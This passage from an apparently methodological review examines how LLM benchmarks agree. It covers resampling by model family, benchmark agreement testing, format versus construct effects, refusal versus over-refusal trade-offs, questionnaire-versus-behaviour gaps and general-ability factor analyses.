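A standard formula from survey research shows how much such similarity costs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts written from the same template, and it works in much the same way for models from the same family:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family. Suppose a table has 40 models in eight families of five, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of models is 40/3, or about 13. A correlation of 0.70 would have an interval of about 0.25 to 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.83 for 40 unrelated models. The formula was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide for correlations.

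Resampling whole families, as Desai and colleagues did, avoids having to estimate ρ. The correlation is recalculated for each resample, and the middle 95% of these values is the confidence interval. If members of a family have similar scores, omitting or repeating a whole family changes the correlation more than omitting or repeating scattered individuals would, so the interval is wider.

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a study of conversations between models, resampled whole pairings of models instead of single conversations, and its intervals became about 1.5 times as wide. Losing more than half of a set of independent cases would widen them by the same amount.

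*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares 26 to 29 models on forecasting and resamples them one by one, which probably makes its confidence intervals too narrow if many of the models are related. Within a single line of models, it uses a permutation test, which compares the observed correlation with those from every possible ordering of the scores. Five models have 120 orderings, so a perfect match or reversal would occur by chance 1.7% of the time (2 in 120).

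Even resampling by family may not be enough, because it treats models from different families as independent. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes whichever company built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

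### How researchers' choices change the verdict

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) examined what it calls benchmark agreement testing, in which researchers validate a new benchmark by correlating it with established ones, usually one or two. They may take a high correlation as evidence that the new benchmark measures the same ability or that a cheaper version can replace the original, and a low one as evidence that it measures something new. Perlitz and colleagues collected results up to January 2024 for more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, and found that several seemingly minor choices in the testing could reverse the conclusion.

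The choice of reference benchmark can affect how much agreement is found. AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Its correlation with MT-Bench, used here to test models' answers in conversation, was only 0.57. A researcher with a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted AlpacaEval 2 when comparing it with Chatbot Arena but rejected it when comparing it with MT-Bench, even though those two benchmarks correlated at 0.87 with each other. Each figure comes from a random sample of 20 models, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

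The choice of models mattered at least as much. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included. With the smallest sets of models, the standard deviation of the results approached 0.25.

Correlations between benchmarks were also lower for models next to each other in the ranking than for the same number of models from the whole range, as range restriction predicts. When Perlitz and colleagues divided the models by quality, the average correlation was just under 0.5 for the weakest group, under 0.2 for the middle group and about 0.3 for the strongest. Two benchmarks can therefore agree well overall and still disagree about which of the leading models is best.

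Finally, the verdict depended on the coefficient. Across pairs of benchmarks, the Pearson correlation was typically about 0.2 higher than the Kendall correlation:

Pearson = 0.86 × Kendall + 0.21

A pair with a Kendall correlation of 0.65 would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.77, so it would fail a threshold of 0.7 on Kendall but pass it on Pearson. Such gaps are expected because the two coefficients have different scales. For bell-shaped scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.49. Yet a 2021 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, which Perlitz and colleagues discuss, used a threshold of 0.8 for both rank and score correlations.

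### Recommendations and BenchBench

Perlitz and colleagues recommend four changes:

- Compare the new benchmark with an average of all the suitable established ones. They average each model's win rate, which is the share of the other models that it beats on a benchmark.
- Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of quality.
- Report agreement separately for groups of different sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20 models that are next to each other in the ranking.
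- Replace the fixed threshold with a comparison. The researcher finds out how strongly other benchmarks correlate with the same reference, and the new one passes if it is less than one standard deviation below their average.

For instance, if the other benchmarks' correlations with the reference averaged 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10, a new benchmark would need a correlation above 0.60.

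To test the advice, they measured how much the results of agreement tests varied with and without it:

| Recommendation followed | Standard deviation of the correlations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Averaged reference | 0.23 |
| Choice of coefficient | 0.23 |
| Choice of models | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.10 |

The lower figures mean that two researchers who follow the advice are more likely to reach the same verdict, but the verdict could still be wrong. For example, an averaged reference can mislead if its benchmarks share a fault. The comparative threshold also depends on the quality of the existing benchmarks. If their correlations with the reference averaged only 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20, a new benchmark could pass with 0.21. If the correlations are roughly bell-shaped, about 84% of benchmarks will pass whatever their quality.

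Perlitz and colleagues also released BenchBench, software that carries out the procedure. The user chooses a set of reference benchmarks, and the package suggests which models to test. After the user enters the new scores, the package reports the agreement at several group sizes. Its leaderboard ranks benchmarks by their agreement with the chosen references. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, a 2025 workshop version of the paper, also presents the recommendations and BenchBench.

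Later studies have taken a similar approach, though not necessarily because of this paper. Desai and colleagues, who do not cite it, used 53 models and compared each benchmark with all the others with the same label. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports the Kendall correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a field, such as the 0.85 between two reasoning benchmarks, DROP and BIG-bench Hard. Comparing a benchmark with all its peers makes it harder to pick a reference that gives a favorable result.

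Diddee and colleagues went further than the recommendations by using a measure of rank divergence that subtracts the disagreement a small number of questions would cause anyway. But they used eight models, fewer than the recommended ten.

The comparative threshold and the separate results for closely ranked models have had less influence. Desai and colleagues use neither. They kept a benchmark in their analysis only if the best model outscored the median one by at least 5% of the possible range of scores. MT-Bench would fail this rule as a test of the 21 judges if the score were simple agreement with the human experts, because the best judge agreed with them 85.1% of the time, excluding ties, and the median judge 83.2%.

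Perlitz and colleagues did not correct their correlations for unreliable scores, but named this as future work. Desai and colleagues did not correct theirs either. Most of their benchmarks had enough questions that a correction would make little difference, but their sample of MATH had only 30, so its correlations with other benchmarks are probably too low.

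## Shared format as a rival explanation of agreement

Random error makes sound benchmarks agree less than they should, while a shared format can make benchmarks agree even though they measure different things. In the invented matrix, skill at a format adds 0.25 to the correlation between two benchmarks that use it, while a shared construct adds 0.16. Desai and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real benchmarks.

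### Eleven constructs and 48 usable benchmarks

Desai and colleagues sorted their 56 benchmarks into 11 constructs. Four are capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other seven concern safety: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless requests that look harmful, safety detection (recognising unsafe text), bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Some labels are very broad. "Reasoning" includes GSM8K's word problems, questions from the American law school admission test, and a task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing.

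The main analysis left out eight benchmarks. Four of them (BoolQ, IMDB, CIVICS and the stereotype part of DecodingTrust) barely separated the models. The other four (WikiFact, Dyck, bAbI and an abstract reasoning task) ranked models differently from the HELM project.

The bAbI benchmark shows how format can distort a ranking. The prompt told models to respond with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction would get these wrong, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. Leaving such benchmarks out made sense, but the 48 remaining benchmarks probably depend less on format than benchmarks in general do.

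Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires every construct to be measured in every format, and existing benchmarks fall far short of this. Desai and colleagues therefore compared the average correlation between benchmarks that shared a construct with the average between benchmarks that did not. They examined format separately, in smaller groups of benchmarks in which it varied.

### Agreement within and between constructs

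Benchmarks of the same capability agreed more than benchmarks of the same safety construct, with an average correlation 0.29 higher. The gap was wider among newer models (0.38) than among older ones (0.21). For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

However, when summarisation was excluded, two benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly, on average, than two benchmarks of different capabilities. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark was about as good a guide to its rank on a knowledge benchmark as to its rank on another reasoning benchmark. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these data don't support treating reasoning and knowledge as separate constructs.

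Summarisation was the only capability that stood apart from the others, and it was also the only one with its own scoring rule. Both of its benchmarks use ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with a reference summary. Summarising may be a distinct ability, or ROUGE-2 may rank models differently from the other scoring rules, and the correlations would look the same in either case.

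Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety constructs. The average difference in absolute correlation was 0.04.

The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues gave models higher refusal scores for declining harmful requests and higher over-refusal scores for answering harmless ones. The average correlation between the two scores was −0.42, so models that were better at declining harmful requests tended to decline more harmless ones too.

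Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found an even stronger opposition. Across 134 models, two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89 with each other but between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of over-refusal. Averaging all three would hide this trade-off and count refusal twice.

What counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the norms of the setting, so Desai and colleagues do not take weak agreement among safety benchmarks as evidence that the benchmarks are badly made.

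### One latent trait or two

A correlation between total scores ignores which questions each model got right. Desai and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer simply as right or wrong. It uses item response theory, a set of statistical models that psychologists developed to predict a person's answer to each question on a test. In the simplest version, the prediction depends on only two numbers:

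P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ − b))]

Here θ is the test-taker's level on an unobserved, or latent, trait, and b is the difficulty of the question. A model with a θ of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2.

If two benchmarks measure the same trait, a single trait level θ for each model should predict its answers to both, whereas different traits would require two levels per model. For example, a model might have a level of 1 on reasoning and −1 on refusal. With separate traits, its chance of passing a question of difficulty 0 is 73% on the reasoning benchmark and 27% on the refusal benchmark. With a single trait, its level would have to be somewhere in between, perhaps 0, which would predict 50% for both.

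For each pair of benchmarks, the test works as follows:

1. Take the same number of questions from both benchmarks and hide 20% of the models' results.
2. Using the other 80%, estimate one trait per model for the two benchmarks together, then a separate trait for each benchmark.
3. Predict the hidden results both ways and compare the accuracy of the predictions.
4. Repeat with ten different random selections of hidden results and average the outcomes.

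The measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the prediction gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The test result is the AUC with two traits minus the AUC with one, so a value near zero means that one trait is enough.

| Benchmarks compared | Gain in AUC from a second trait |
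|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability, average | 0.012 |
| Ethics with capability | 0.012 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety construct, average | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

These results mostly match the correlations. Adding a second trait produced a slightly larger gain for two reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, which again suggests that the labels do not mark separate abilities. The published confidence intervals are very narrow, often about ±0.001, but they come from resampling the questions, so they do not show how much the results would change with different models.

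The largest gain, between refusal and over-refusal, is harder to interpret. A single trait in this equation can only raise the chance of success on both benchmarks or lower it on both. If one tendency to refuse helps a model on refusal and hurts it on over-refusal, the test will favour two traits even when one is enough. Desai and colleagues knew of this problem and reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they describe no such reversal for over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose method allows a factor to affect benchmarks in opposite directions, placed HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard at opposite ends of a single factor, which they called refusal strictness.

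The equation also assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected this assumption for all eight safety benchmarks they studied, because sharpness varied roughly tenfold within each one. The one-trait and two-trait predictions both rely on the assumption, so its failure does not obviously favour either.

A more serious problem is that a single benchmark may already contain several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal*, examined 81 models' results on HarmBench, which contains direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Using the same simple equation as Desai and colleagues, they found that giving each type of request its own trait cut the prediction error on hidden results from 0.330 to 0.263. (The measure, log-loss,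 is lower when the predicted probabilities are closer to what happened.)

The traits for direct requests and scenarios correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text, and much less on whether it classifies the request as harmful. Two refusal benchmarks could therefore seem to need separate traits only because they contain different mixtures of requests. Desai and colleagues accept that their test assumes one trait per benchmark, and they treat a poor result as a reason to examine the benchmark further, not as proof that it is invalid.

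### Format against construct

Desai and colleagues first tested for format effects among benchmarks of bias, several of which report separate scores for gender and race. If the scores mainly reflected the kind of bias, gender bias scores on BBQ, for example, should correlate more strongly with gender bias scores on DecodingTrust than with racial bias scores on BBQ. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different kinds of bias on the same benchmark than between scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks.

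Campbell and Fiske's third criterion is meant to detect this failure. Format may not be the only cause, since the makers of a benchmark usually apply one definition of bias to both gender and race, and another team may define it differently. Whatever the cause, the "gender bias" scores mostly reflected which benchmark they came from.

Desai and colleagues next grouped the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks by how similarly they ranked the models. These benchmarks came in three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers graded by a language model. The benchmarks graded by a language model mostly formed their own group. SGBench-mcq, the only multiple-choice refusal benchmark, joined the other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of the other refusal benchmarks.

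To compare the two influences, they fitted a regression in which each observation is a pair of benchmarks:

correlation = a + β₁ × same construct + β₂ × same format + remainder

The ordinary formulas for statistical significance do not apply here, because each benchmark appears in many pairs. Desai and colleagues used a partial Mantel test, which shuffles the benchmarks many times and measures how often the shuffled data produce a coefficient as large as the real one.

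| How the regression divides formats | Format coefficient | Construct coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Graded by a language model, or not | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three formats, format and construct both mattered, but format mattered about twice as much. With two, the effect of construct disappeared.

The second result is weaker than it looks because format and construct almost coincide. According to the paper's tables, the regression covers ten refusal benchmarks, eight of reasoning and two of comprehension. Language models grade nine of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others. The 190 possible pairs divide like this:

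| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | 65 | 9 |
| Different construct | 26 | 90 |

Only pairs that share a construct or a format, but not both, can separate the two influences. Nine pairs share a construct but not a format, and all of them include SGBench-mcq. Another 26 share a format but not a construct. Ten of these include SGBench-mcq, and the other 16 pair reasoning with comprehension, which might agree for other reasons. The conclusion that format outweighs construct therefore depends heavily on that one benchmark. The regression with three formats is better evidence, because reasoning appears in two of them.

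The format coefficient also depends on the choice of constructs. Desai and colleagues included only constructs with benchmarks in more than one format, which ruled out over-refusal. Language models grade all three over-refusal benchmarks, so including them would have added 27 same-format pairs, each joining an over-refusal benchmark to a graded refusal benchmark. Refusal and over-refusal correlate negatively on average, so a shared format clearly does not force benchmarks to agree, and these pairs would almost certainly have reduced the coefficient.

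The choice of grader seems to matter little. When Desai and colleagues regraded the answers to four sets of safety prompts with Llama 3.3 70B instead of Qwen3-30B, the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. Several of the other refusal benchmarks have their own specialised graders, so the group does not depend on a single model's quirks. The graders might still share a weakness, such as mistaking a cautious tone for a refusal.

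Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results show a similar overlap between constructs and scoring. They found three factors behind eight safety benchmarks:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

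AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusal of harmful requests, but neither falls under the refusal strictness factor. Each is grouped with a benchmark that has a different purpose but similar scoring. The "contextual harm" factor may therefore partly reflect the use of a program that searches answers for set phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names only summarise which benchmarks grouped together. Rescoring the same AdvBench answers with a language model would show whether the benchmark moves to the first factor.

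### The relabelling test

Desai and colleagues also asked whether individual benchmarks had the wrong label. Their relabelling test compares a benchmark's agreement with two groups:

relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with the proposed construct − average |ρ| with the current construct

The bars mean that the statistic ignores the sign of each correlation. If a bias benchmark had an average correlation of 0.50 with reasoning benchmarks and 0.35 with other bias benchmarks, the statistic would be 0.15, which favours relabelling it as a reasoning benchmark. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole families of models 5,000 times.

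The main case was BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias. It produces a bias score and an accuracy score, and companies report accuracy more often. A 2023 factor analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had already linked BBQ with reasoning. The new test supported that link, with a statistic of 0.15 for BBQ-accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

A sample item suggests why. In the passage, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable" because the passage contains nothing about strength. A model may choose John because it associates men with strength, or because it fails to detect that the information is missing.

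Accuracy does not distinguish between these errors. Suppose two models each answer 100 such items. The first gets 20 wrong and picks the stereotyped person in all 20. The second gets 40 wrong and picks the stereotyped person in 20 and the other person in 20. The first model scores 80% and the second 60%, although only the first shows bias.

Desai and colleagues report that BBQ-accuracy was the only bias benchmark OpenAI used in releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Training a model to reason better could raise its BBQ-accuracy without changing its stereotypes.

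The test alone would not justify calling BBQ a reasoning benchmark. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so a moderate correlation with another group of benchmarks is enough to qualify one for relabelling. Format may also contribute to BBQ's agreement with reasoning benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy, like the scores on several of them, is the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, whereas many other bias scores measure a gap between groups of people. The sample item is stronger evidence because it shows how poor reasoning lowers the score.

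Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, gives models details such as a person's age, education, race and gender, and asks them to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. A model scores worse when its predictions differ more between groups. The relabelling statistic was 0.14 in favour of knowledge, but the correlation with knowledge benchmarks was negative. Models that know more about real inequalities may reproduce them in their predictions. Desai and colleagues chose this hypothesis after seeing the correlations they used to test it, so the p-value of 0.002 overstates the evidence.

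OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, served as a contrast. The statistics for moving it to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension were all between −0.62 and −0.52, so it clearly belonged with the other over-refusal benchmarks. This shows that the test does not relabel every benchmark as a measure of capability. However, all three over-refusal benchmarks had the same grader and scoring rule, so shared format could account for some of their agreement.

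### Questionnaires and observed behaviour

Agreement is most informative when the methods are very different. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models' self-reports on a questionnaire with their responses to ordinary requests.

The questionnaire had 240 statements about tendencies such as refusing ambiguous requests, which models rated on a five-point scale, and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. Each model answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the statements produced five traits:

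- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

The answers were very consistent. Each trait had an internal reliability of at least 0.93, and Contreras found the same five traits when analysing the two halves of the data separately.

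For the comparison, each model responded five times to each of 20 everyday prompts, which gave 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all the responses on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
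| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' own questionnaire answers matched neither set of ratings well. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Unreliable ratings can't explain the whole gap, because the reliability of people's ratings was between 0.31 and 0.62, which would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 with a perfect questionnaire.

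Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction for unreliability, but the uncorrected figure has a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

A researcher who had only the questionnaire could easily have mistaken its consistency for validity. Its two halves would give each model similar scores for guardedness, but both sets of scores would misidentify the models that people find guarded.

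The questionnaire's statements and scenarios covered the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Changing the type of question was enough to remove the agreement, so Contreras accepts that the gap between questionnaire and behaviour may come from a general sensitivity to format. The study therefore does not prove that self-description itself is the problem.

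The result for responsiveness suggests another shared influence. The questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. Language models produced both the questionnaire answers and the judges' ratings, so both may reflect similar notions of a good assistant. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, validating a model's self-description against another model's judgment would make the questionnaire look much more valid than it is.

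### When a format effect is an error

*Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* (Maul, 2013) gives the usual definition of a method effect, which is variation in scores that some feature of the procedure adds beyond what the attribute produces. Whether a format effect is an error therefore depends on what the attribute includes. The bAbI result was plainly an error, because reasoning does not include the ability to give a two-word answer in one word, but multiple-choice effects are harder to classify.

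In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for clues in the answer options by training a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge, where guessing gives 10%. Any credit a model gains from such clues is an error under every reasonable definition of knowledge. The experiment shows that the clues exist, but not how much other models rely on them when they can also see the question.

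Even without clues, choosing an answer is a different task from producing one. Chandak and colleagues gave one model difficult problems from MATH both with and without options. Its multiple-choice results agreed poorly with its free-answer results, at 0.26 after correction for chance. Most of the mismatches were problems it got right only when it could see the options. On two other benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, switching to free answers changed the ranking of models. Several of OpenAI's smaller models rose, and some open-weight models fell.

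To help students, a model must produce answers itself, because a student who asks a chatbot a question does not supply four options. A multiple-choice benchmark does not test this part of the ability. Multiple choice may be the better format for testing whether a model can recognise a correct statement, because scores on written answers would also reflect how fluently the model writes, which is irrelevant to that ability.

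The same reasoning applies to refusal. A deployed model has to decline a harmful request in its own words, whereas SGBench-mcq requires it to choose between two labelled options. A model might be good at recognising the safer option and still comply when someone makes the request directly. If so, SGBench-mcq measures a different ability from the other refusal benchmarks, and the "format effect" in the regression is partly a difference in construct.

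Graders of free answers can introduce errors. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length in words, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Verbosity was meant to capture unnecessary additions, so the judges seem to have relied too much on length. Chandak and colleagues reduced this kind of error by giving the grader a reference answer, so that it only had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. Recent models did this almost as consistently as two people. The method works only for questions with a single correct answer, and Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the original questions for this and similar reasons.

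A researcher can separate the effect of the grader from the effect of having to produce an answer by changing one at a time. Having people regrade the same free answers tests the first, and asking the same questions with and without answer options tests the second. Most correlation studies compare different benchmarks in different formats, which changes the questions as well.

Studies that ask the same questions in multiple-choice and free-answer formats have had mixed results. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 questions about the news to six chatbots in both formats. Accuracy was lower with free answers, but the ranking of the chatbots did not change. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models on questions about images, and the Kendall correlation between the two formats ranged from 0.09 on one benchmark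 to 0.67 on another.

The effect of format can depend on the construct in tests of people too. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) gave 199 eighth-grade students mathematics and verbal comprehension questions, each in one free-answer and two multiple-choice formats. The mathematics tests appeared to measure the same ability in every format, but the free-answer test of verbal comprehension measured something different from both multiple-choice tests. A researcher who finds that format doesn't affect what a test measures for one construct therefore can't assume the same for another.

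Treating format as part of the ability also changes what counts as discriminant evidence. In the invented matrix, free-answer reasoning and free-answer knowledge correlate at 0.74, and 0.25 of that correlation comes from skill at free answers. Anyone who counts producing an answer as part of reasoning must also count it as part of knowledge. The 0.25 is then a real overlap between the two constructs, and improving the format would not remove it.

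## General ability as a rival explanation of agreement

General ability can make benchmarks agree even when they test largely unrelated skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A correlation of 0.70 between two reasoning benchmarks would therefore be unremarkable. Desai and colleagues failed to separate reasoning from knowledge, which fits the same pattern.

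The range of models tested explains part of the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that scores on one of the benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

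### Principal components and factors

In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

In the invented matrix of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the first component gives all four benchmarks equal weight. Each benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4, and the component's share of it is

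(1 + 0.74 + 0.65 + 0.49) / 4 = 0.72

The next component, the difference between the two formats, accounts for 15% of the variance, and the one after that, the difference between reasoning and knowledge, accounts for about 10%.

In the example, general ability accounts for 49% of the variance, contributing 0.49 to each score's variance of 1. The component's share is larger, at 72%, because reasoning, knowledge and the two format skills each affect two of the four benchmarks, so their effects do not average out. With more constructs and formats, they would average out better and the gap between the two percentages would be smaller.

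Factor analysis fits the latent factor model, x = Lf + e, which attributes the correlations between benchmarks to a few shared influences. Kearns shows that principal component analysis amounts to the same model with the error term, e, set to zero. An oddity in one benchmark's instructions can therefore affect the components, whereas factor analysis would mostly assign its effect to e.

Both methods require researchers to decide how many dimensions to keep. Parallel analysis, a common procedure, keeps only those larger than the ones found in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks.

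### Removing general ability from a correlation

A partial correlation measures how strongly two benchmarks agree among models with the same general ability. If x and y are the benchmarks and g is general ability, the formula is

r(xy without g) = [r(xy) − r(xg) × r(yg)] / √{[1 − r(xg)²] × [1 − r(yg)²]}

Every benchmark in the invented example has a loading of 0.7 on general ability, and so a correlation of 0.7 with it. Controlling for general ability reduces the correlation between the two reasoning benchmarks from 0.65 to (0.65 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 0.31.

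| What the benchmarks share besides general ability | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Format | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0 |

Benchmarks that share neither construct nor format no longer correlate, so the remaining correlation of 0.31 is evidence that the reasoning benchmarks share something more specific than general ability. But format still has an effect, and the benchmarks still fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, now by 0.18 instead of 0.09.

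Nobody can observe general ability directly, so researchers have to use an index made from other benchmarks. Suppose the index correlates at 0.9 with true general ability. Controlling for the index still leaves a correlation of 0.15 between benchmarks that share only general ability, which a careless researcher might mistake for evidence of a shared construct.

General ability may explain the agreement between domains in *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark. It scored 83 models in six domains and found that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. Removing fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, lowered the share only to 76.8%. The creativity factor is therefore unlikely to be just fluid reasoning, but fluid reasoning may be only part of general ability.

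The opposite error is to include the benchmarks under study in the index. If a researcher used the average of the four invented benchmarks as the index, the partial correlation between the two reasoning benchmarks would be −0.25, even though they share a construct.

### The first factor studies of language models

In 1904, Charles Spearman described a general factor in people's test results. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that different tests of human ability typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and that a general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variance.

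*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early analysis of this kind on language models, covering 29 models and 27 tasks from the HELM project. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

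Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models have more than one ability. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which a single general ability could not explain. However, the sample was very small for so many tasks, and their statistical model fitted poorly. It scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

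Ilić and Gignac had far more data, with 591 models and 12 tests. They expected four factors taken from a theory of human intelligence, but the four-factor model produced impossible results, including negative variances. A model with one general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted much better. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, and the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, well above the usual figure for people.

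Some of that difference comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores are more reliable than a person's. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also narrower than a human intelligence battery and, for example, did not measure spatial ability.

The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of model parameters. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

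Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the same pattern to make predictions. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it, such as computation. Fitting one normally means training models of several sizes, which is expensive. The team instead took 77 published models from 21 families. The first principal component of their benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. Within a family, each component followed a simple rule:

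component = θ × log(training computation) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same computation. For the first component, the rule accounted for over 90% of the variation within a family. Ruan and colleagues then used the components to predict performance on harder tasks. They accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The general dimension clearly had predictive value, but much of that dimension seemed to reflect how much computation had gone into each model.

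### Separating ability from size

Kearns warns that researchers using an ordinary factor model can mistake size for an ability, because the model has no variable for size. The model is fitted to explain the correlations as well as possible, so its largest factor ends up as a proxy for size.

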